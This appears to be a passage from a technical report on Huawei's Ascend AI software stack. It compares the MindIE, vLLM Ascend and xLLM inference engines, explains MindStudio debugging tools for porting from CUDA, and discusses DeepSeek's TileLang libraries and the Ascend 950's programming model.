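That part is Motor, which still distributes requests and handles faults. The notice does not affect MindIE SD, the image and video tool. MindIE Turbo's future looks doubtful. Huawei listed a guide to it in the 2.3.0 documentation but not in the 3.0.0 index, and MindIE lists the A2 server as the only hardware Turbo supports. A new vLLM Ascend service should not depend on Turbo.

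### What a MindIE user has to change

An existing service can keep running on MindIE LLM, but serving a newer model will require switching engines. To switch to vLLM, the service's owner sets `engine_type` to `vllm` in Motor's `user_config.json`, either once or, if the service splits prefill and decode, for both types of instance. The `engine_config` block takes vLLM's launch options, such as the model path and tensor parallelism degree. Motor's documentation also allows `sglang`, for the open-source engine SGLang, but recommends vLLM and has the most complete instructions for it.

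Moving to Motor 3.0.0 also requires changing the software underneath to CANN 8.5.1, PyTorch 2.9.0, Mooncake 0.3.9 and version 0.18.0 of both vLLM and vLLM Ascend. Huawei warns against mixing versions, and the upgrade interrupts the service. Huawei planned to maintain this release for only three months. Counting from May, that period ended in August 2026, so a team moving now should look for a later version.

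Applications that send requests in OpenAI's format should need little more than a new address. Those that use the Triton or TGI formats may need new request code. Teams that built their own models from MindIE LLM's modules have the most work, because they have to port those models to vLLM. Every team should repeat its accuracy and speed tests, since the new engine runs different kernels.

### JD.com's comparison of three engines

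The most detailed comparison comes from the makers of a third engine, xLLM, which the Chinese online retailer JD.com uses for its shopping assistant, customer service and other products. *xLLM Technical Report* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares xLLM with release candidates of MindIE 2.1 and vLLM Ascend 0.10.

For DeepSeek-R1 on 16 Ascend 910B chips, xLLM had on average about 1.7 times the throughput of MindIE and 12 times that of vLLM Ascend, so MindIE's throughput was about seven times that of vLLM Ascend. In tests of DeepSeek-V3 on prompts from JD.com's shopping assistant, the ratio was 6.8. The gaps were much smaller for Qwen2-7B, a dense model.

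| Model and test | Limit per output token | vLLM Ascend (tokens/s) | MindIE (tokens/s) | xLLM (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prefill and decode split | 100 ms | not listed | 8,476 | 11,352 |
| DeepSeek-V3, shopping assistant | 80 ms | 21 | 144 | 196 |
| Qwen2-7B, product data, 1 card | not listed | 796 | 945 | 1,002 |
| Qwen2-7B, product data, 4 cards | not listed | 1,273 | 1,693 | 2,425 |

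The latency limits help explain the large gaps on DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues raised the request rate until each engine reached the limit, so a slow engine had to work with a small batch. The number of answers in progress is roughly the throughput multiplied by the time per token. For vLLM Ascend on DeepSeek-V3, that is 21 × 0.08, or fewer than two answers. MindIE had about 12. vLLM Ascend was too slow to batch many requests within 80 ms, but it was not necessarily seven times slower at each calculation. On the 910C, it could not meet the limit for DeepSeek-R1, so Liu and colleagues left it out.

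By the same calculation, MindIE was generating about 850 answers at once in the test that split the phases, with each user receiving ten tokens per second. xLLM's lead was also smaller in that test, 34% instead of roughly 70%, but the two tests had different latency limits and prompt lengths.

JD.com's engineers had an interest in the outcome and knew their own engine best, so xLLM's lead over MindIE needs independent confirmation. The gap between MindIE and vLLM Ascend is more credible because JD.com had no obvious reason to favour one rival over the other, though it was measured on versions from 2025.

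### Whether vLLM Ascend has caught up

vLLM Ascend has changed a great deal since then. Version 0.13.0, from February 2026, included experimental speed improvements for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A 2026 test by the cloud software company Alauda still found MindIE well ahead, on a different model and with vLLM Ascend in a slow configuration.

Alauda's *Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE)* compares MindIE 2.2 with vLLM Ascend 0.18.0 on 910B3 cards. The testers sent one to nine requests per second, for up to five minutes at each rate, and recorded the highest rate each engine achieved. On chat requests with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens, MindIE completed 5.90 requests per second on two cards, while vLLM Ascend completed 2.68. On four cards, the figures were 6.48 and 2.69. With 4,096-token prompts, MindIE's lead on four cards was smaller, at 1.69 requests per second against 1.24.

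Alauda ran vLLM Ascend in eager mode, and the timings suggest that the overhead of launching operators one at a time slowed it down. At five chat requests per second, going from two cards to four cut MindIE's average time between tokens from 109 to 64 ms. vLLM Ascend's average fell only from 292 to 288 ms, as one would expect if the cards were waiting for the host to launch operators.

On coding requests with 1,024-token answers, MindIE's lead grew to a factor of nine or more. The test exaggerates this lead because it lasted only five minutes and vLLM Ascend took about 250 seconds per answer, so few of its answers could finish in time.

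A fair test would compare vLLM Ascend in graph mode with MindIE on DeepSeek-R1, but no published result seems to cover this. By July 2026, vLLM Ascend's release notes mentioned running the full Qwen3-30B-A3B model in graph mode with four-way tensor parallelism, so at least Alauda's test could be repeated in graph mode. The same notes, for the release candidate of version 0.23.0, report that output throughput for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus is about 15% lower than in version 0.18.0 in large services with split phases.

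Alauda seems to have moved away from MindIE. Its later guide, *Validated Models*, covers newer models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5 and leaves MindIE out of the benchmarks.

### Choosing an engine

The model often determines which engine to use. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and other models from 2026 need vLLM Ascend or another engine that is still adding models, however fast MindIE LLM is on older ones. SGLang is one alternative, and its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* gives tuned settings for 8 and 16 A3 cards. Motor's documentation recommends only vLLM, but notes that SGLang can often make good use of opening text shared between requests, as in long conversations or searches by AI agents.

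When MindIE LLM already supports a model, there is little reason to move an established service on A2 or A3 hardware to vLLM Ascend until vLLM Ascend matches its speed on the same prompts. A new service for such a model should normally start on vLLM Ascend, even if it runs somewhat slower, because changing the model later would otherwise mean changing the engine too. If vLLM Ascend is too slow for the service to be affordable, MindIE LLM can serve as a stopgap.

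The chip can also rule out an option. vLLM Ascend supports the A2, A3 and Ascend 950, and some models on the smaller 310P. MindIE LLM's model list covers the A2, the A3 and the Atlas 300I Duo inference card but not the 950, and Motor 3.0.0 has ready-made images only for A2 and A3 machines. Users of the 950 need to test especially carefully. According to the July notes, one compressed version of Qwen3.5-397B could alternate between correct and incorrect answers on that chip, and memory use for DeepSeek V4 Pro could grow until the service failed. Both warnings concern a release candidate, and a final release is a better choice for production.

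xLLM makes most sense for a company with heavy traffic on DeepSeek or Qwen models, where a third more throughput would save many cards. Its code is public and JD.com runs it in production. It can also switch machines between prefill and decode as traffic changes. In JD.com's test on bursty coding requests, this let it serve 1.67 times as many requests as a simpler rule that sends each one to the least busy machine, though the gain was only 1.1 times on steadier traffic. But Huawei's recommendation does not extend to xLLM, so the company would need engineers who can fix faults themselves or with JD.com's help. Before committing, they should replay a sample of their own traffic on xLLM and on a current vLLM Ascend in graph mode, with the same latency limit for both.

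## Finding faults with MindStudio and the cost of moving from CUDA

MindStudio has separate tools for programs that run slowly, give wrong results or crash, and most have a close Nvidia counterpart. These tools help engineers find faults, but users have to do more of the repair work themselves on Ascend than on Nvidia. In Yu's field study, two models worked only after twelve changes to the serving engine's code. DeepSeek's new software and the design of the Ascend 950 make fast operators easier to write, but they would not have made those changes unnecessary.

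Huawei's *MindStudio* lists nearly 20 tools. These are the main ones for a port:

| Problem | MindStudio tool | What it records | Nvidia counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow job | msProf or Ascend PyTorch Profiler | Time spent computing, communicating and idle | Nsight Systems |
| Slow operator | msOpProf | Performance of one kernel, on a chip or in simulation | Nsight Compute |
| Wrong numbers | msProbe | Inputs and outputs of layers and operators | Polygraphy, for TensorRT models |
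| Crash in a kernel | msSanitizer and msDebug | Memory and timing errors; variables at each step | Compute Sanitizer and CUDA-GDB |

Huawei released msProf on GitCode on 30 December 2025, according to its *MindStudio Profiler* (2025). Huawei's *MindStudio Training Tools* (2025) describes the whole training toolchain as open source from 31 December, the deadline Xu had set.

### Looking for unsupported functions before a port

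PyTorch Analyse, part of msTransplant, reads training scripts written for GPUs and doesn't need an NPU. According to Huawei's *Migration Analysis*, it lists the functions that Ascend lacks in `unsupported_api.csv` and those whose status is unclear in `unknown_api.csv`. The team has to replace the functions in the first file and should test those in the second with small programs. A separate mode checks third-party libraries, where an unsupported function may be several calls deep.

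A port can still fail when the list is empty, because the tool looks up function names, and a function that exists on Ascend may fail for a particular input shape or number format. The tool also lags behind PyTorch. The version for CANN 9.0.0 accepts scripts for four PyTorch releases, the newest of which is 2.8.0, whereas torch_npu has reached 2.14.0.

msTransplant can also convert the script. The user adds an import at the top, and the tool redirects CUDA calls to the NPU while the program runs. Huawei lists several exceptions, including the FusedAdam optimizer from Nvidia's Apex library, which users must replace themselves. Teams that use MindSpeed LLM's or vLLM Ascend's own code will need msTransplant mainly for their custom additions.

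### A slow run

To find out why a job is slower on Ascend than on a GPU, the team records one training step on each machine. The GPU script uses PyTorch's `torch.profiler`, and the NPU script uses `torch_npu.profiler` with almost the same settings. The command `msprof-analyze compare` then divides each step into three parts:

step time = computing + uncovered communication + free time

Uncovered communication is the time a chip spends exchanging data while not computing. Free time is when it does neither, often because the host processor has not yet launched the next operator.

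Suppose a step takes 1.0 second on the GPU and 1.5 seconds on the NPU, with computing up from 0.80 to 0.85 seconds, uncovered communication from 0.15 to 0.20, and free time from 0.05 to 0.45. Faster kernels would hardly help, so the team should look at the host first, as Huawei's engineers did with Pangu Ultra MoE. If computing had grown most, the spreadsheet from Huawei's *compare* tool would show which operators lost the most time, and msOpProf could examine the worst of them. *Compare* warns that detailed recording can itself lengthen communication and free time, so it is sensible to check the results with a second, lighter recording.

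In a cluster, the team also has to compare the chips. Huawei's *Table Structures of Recipe Results and cluster_analysis.db Deliverables* suggests looking for a slow chip when the longest and shortest times differ by more than 5%. The chip that spends longest on communication is often a healthy one that finished early and is waiting for the others. The `slow_rank` analysis therefore counts how many exchanges each chip delayed. Other analyses show whether a chip has dropped below its normal 1,800 MHz and whether some experts in an MoE model receive far more tokens than others.

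### Wrong numbers

msProbe helps find the point where a calculation goes wrong. It records what enters and leaves each module of a model, each PyTorch function, or both. The team runs the same input through the same weights on Ascend and on a system it trusts, then compares the recordings with `msprobe compare`. Full recordings can fill a disk quickly, so msProbe can save only summary statistics instead.

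The result is a table with a row for each recorded step. The guidance for vLLM-MetaX, a vLLM plugin for another Chinese chipmaker's hardware that also uses msProbe, is to look for the first row marked "No". Later steps may fail only because they received bad data from that one.

For example, Yu found a fault in the vLLM Ascend plugin when running DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an added vision component. The model passes several parallel versions of each token's data from layer to layer, and Yu had divided the layers into two pipeline stages. At the end of the first stage, the plugin merged the parallel versions into one, and the second stage then made identical copies of the result. The arrays had the right shape and the program reported no error, but the answers were wrong.

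In a layer-by-layer comparison, every output of the first stage up to the merge would match the trusted run. The next layer's input would not match, although nothing should have changed between the two. That places the fault in the handover between stages and rules out the kernels on either side. Yu fixed it by sending all the versions between stages and merging them only after the last layer.

Yu recommends such comparisons but does not name msProbe. A trusted run of a 540 GB model is expensive, but this fault appears only with more than one pipeline stage, so a team could have found it without a GPU by cutting the model down to a few layers and comparing a one-stage run on Ascend with a two-stage run.

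If the first mismatch is inside an operator, msProbe can run that operator separately on the NPU and the GPU with the recorded input. Huawei uses a high-precision CPU calculation as the reference for both. Without this reference, a difference between the NPU and GPU results would not show which is less accurate.

In version 0.18.0 of vLLM Ascend, msProbe worked only in eager mode, so it could miss a fault that graph mode itself caused. The newer edition of vLLM's *MSProbe Debugging Guide* describes a way to record data in graph mode.

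### A crash

When a kernel fails on the chip, the error message may contain little information about the cause. Yu's services stopped intermittently with error code 507015 or 507035, one for each of the chip's two kinds of computing core. The log also recorded that a memory-transfer engine had used an out-of-range address, but Yu could not tell from the serving logs which operator had caused the fault.

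The host launches operators without waiting for each to finish, so it may not detect a failure until several operators later. Setting `ASCEND_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1` makes it wait after every launch, which slows the program but usually identifies the failed operator. `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1` does the same on Nvidia hardware.

The engineer can then run the operator under msSanitizer. Huawei's *MindStudio Operator Tools* lists checks for invalid memory access, cores that interfere with each other's data, values read before the program has set them, and faulty synchronization. Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer has the same four checks. If msSanitizer's report points to a line of code but does not explain the error, msDebug can stop the kernel at that line and display its variables.

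Both tools work best on a small program that fails every time. Yu's crashes depended on the load and the input shapes, so reproducing them could take longer than fixing them.

A "Segmentation fault" with no other detail usually comes from the host program, and msSanitizer is the wrong tool in that case. Huawei lists two known causes in scripts converted with msTransplant. One is a library that loads TensorBoard, and the other is comparing two scalars on different devices. Running the script with `python -X faulthandler` shows where it stopped.

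### Serving DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 chips

Yu ran two services with vLLM Ascend. In one, an eight-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded twenty other language models' answers to questions about values and safety. In the other, the vision model ran at 16 bits and answered questions about images.

The twelve patches repaired the plugin's code for loading models, running them and calculating attention. Several of the faults had gone unnoticed because the plugin's reference set-up used text only and a single pipeline stage. The vision model needed two stages, since its weights did not fit on eight 64 GB chips and its attention design ruled out splitting each layer more than eight ways. In one case, the plugin set aside memory for sparse attention only for models labelled text-only. A successful launch was therefore a poor test of the port, because the vision service started normally and then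 crashed on its first real prompt.

Yu also gave up speed for reliability. The vision service ran in eager mode, without sequence parallelism or the kernel that combines mixture-of-experts computation with communication. For the grading service, Yu found it safest to turn off speculative decoding, a method that guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. A watchdog program tested the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a chip fault. Each start took several minutes.

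The grading service's throughput peaked at about four request streams and fell sharply at six. Each stream must have carried many requests at once, since dozens were waiting at six streams, so the peak does not mean that 16 chips could serve only four users. Yu attributes the low peak to Ascend's software rather than to poor tuning, but never ran the same job on GPUs, so the study cannot show how much better CUDA would have done.

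Yu tested one machine and one engine series, and chose models that use the least mature parts of the plugin. The code for these models was also new, since DeepSeek released V4-Pro, the larger model in the family, only in April 2026. A dense text model would probably have needed far fewer repairs.

Both services worked in the end. The vision model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, matching or exceeding the result from its original framework. Yu concludes that engineering work costs more than the hardware, but doesn't report working hours or prices.

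Yu expects later releases to fix several of the defects, but does not link the patches to public bug reports or particular releases. A team that upgrades should therefore remove the patches one at a time and repeat the test that exposed each defect.

### Where the gap with CUDA lies

**Operators** can be missing, or present but slow. PyTorch Analyse finds many of the missing ones, but slow ones can be found only by measuring. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks a matrix kernel for each input shape. Over 80,000 shapes, it was on average 1.85 times as fast as Huawei's own library, and it made five recommendation models 1.09 to 1.48 times as fast. Several of the researchers work at Huawei, so they had little reason to make the company's library look bad. But recommendation models use unusually long,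 narrow matrices, so a language model would probably gain less.

Most of Yu's patches dealt with combinations of features. Pipeline parallelism, image input and sparse attention may each work alone but fail together. Lists of supported features seldom cover such combinations, so a team has to test its exact configuration with real prompts.

Compilers matter when the operator library has no suitable kernel. Yu's version of vLLM Ascend could not generate one on demand, according to its start-up log. Users can check the same log to see whether a newer version can.

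**Error messages** differ less between Ascend and CUDA than Yu's account suggests. CUDA also reports "an illegal memory access" without naming the operator, often well after the access happened. CUDA's advantage is that someone else has usually met the same error and published a solution.

Documentation for Ascend is extensive but uneven. For example, the guide to MindStudio's automatic tuning adviser lists CANN versions only up to 8.0.RC1 and PyTorch versions only up to 2.1.0. It does not list CANN 9, and Huawei warns that data from unlisted CANN versions may cause unpredictable problems.

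The number of developers affects all the other parts, because bugs get fixed sooner when more people run into them. CANN has thousands of active community members, while Nvidia counts millions of CUDA developers. The two companies count different things, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### DeepSeek's software for Ascend

Reuters' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026) reported that DeepSeek released programming tools and libraries for Ascend on 30 September 2026. This is the best evidence that the gap is closing, because DeepSeek had run into the problems itself. According to Tom's Hardware, it had tried to train a model on Ascend and gone back to Nvidia, partly because of gaps in CANN.

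The main item is a version of TileLang, a language for writing kernels in Python-like code instead of directly in CUDA or Ascend C. Users divide a large calculation into blocks, called tiles, and choose which memory each tile occupies. The compiler then works out most of the data transfers and synchronization. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, a Chinese technology report, says that a matrix multiplication takes just over 30 lines in TileLang, compared with more than 500 in conventional CUDA.

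The five libraries match ones that DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia chips. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, reproduces most of the company's statement:

- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices.
- DeepEP moves data between chips.
- TileKernels handles vector operations and memory access.
- FlashMLA calculates sparse attention.
- DeepSelect picks out the data a model needs.

DeepSeek says that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast version on Ascend, and that the libraries come close to the hardware's limit in several key tests, but its statement gives no figures for those tests. The detailed benchmarks in 雷峰网's report were run on Nvidia and AMD chips, so they are of little use for judging Ascend. The report also claims that one program can run on every chip, but DeepSeek promises only a matching Ascend version of each operator, not necessarily with the same source code.

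The release narrows the gap in operators and, to some extent, in compilers. A team that designs a new attention mechanism could write its own kernel without waiting for Huawei. New kernels might also have prevented some of Yu's crashes, but none of the twelve patches Yu describes repaired a kernel. A faster FlashMLA would still have received the wrong data from the first pipeline stage.

According to 雷峰网, DeepSeek also still has to adapt the rest of its training software and replace Nvidia's communication library with Huawei's, where a small error could spoil a whole training run without warning. At the time of the release, DeepSeek still trained mainly on Nvidia hardware.

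Owners of older chips may also benefit less. TileLang's official support is for the Ascend 950, and DeepSeek and Huawei jointly tuned the software for a system of 128 such chips. A separate project, TileLang-Ascend, also runs on A3 machines. AscendNPU IR's *TileLang Integration* explains that TileLang-Ascend code can be compiled for the chip through either Huawei's open compiler layer or Ascend C.

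AI coding tools may further reduce the work of porting. An analyst quoted in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* estimates that they cut the time to tune software for a chip "from months to weeks". The ForgeTrain agents' engine makes this plausible for a single model, but the agents could check their work against MindSpeed's results, and a team with a new model may have no such reference.

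### CUDA-style threads on the Ascend 950

Kernels for the Ascend 910 differ from CUDA kernels partly because the chips differ. The 910 uses SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction processes a whole block of numbers. Programmers also have to route the data themselves. According to Zhou and colleagues, for a matrix multiplication programmers copy a tile from main memory to a first buffer and from there to two smaller ones. The cube unit multiplies the contents, and another unit writes the result back. The programmer has to specify when each unit waits for the one before it.

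CUDA uses SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads). The programmer writes the steps for one thread, which typically computes one element of the result, and the GPU runs thousands of copies. While some threads wait for data, the hardware switches to others, so the programmer does less scheduling by hand.

The Ascend 950 supports both SIMD, which Xu presented as the way to process regular blocks, and SIMT, for scattered data. The smallest read from memory also shrinks from 512 bytes on the 910 to 128 on the 950. If a program needs 128 bytes from each of many separate places, three quarters of what a 910 reads is wasted. A 950 can avoid this if the data are aligned.

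This should make it easier to port CUDA kernels that look up table entries or sort tokens by expert. It will help less with matrix multiplication and the main part of attention, which still depend on the cube unit and its buffers. Developers still need to rewrite existing CUDA code, because the 950 organizes work as CUDA does but uses a different language and libraries.
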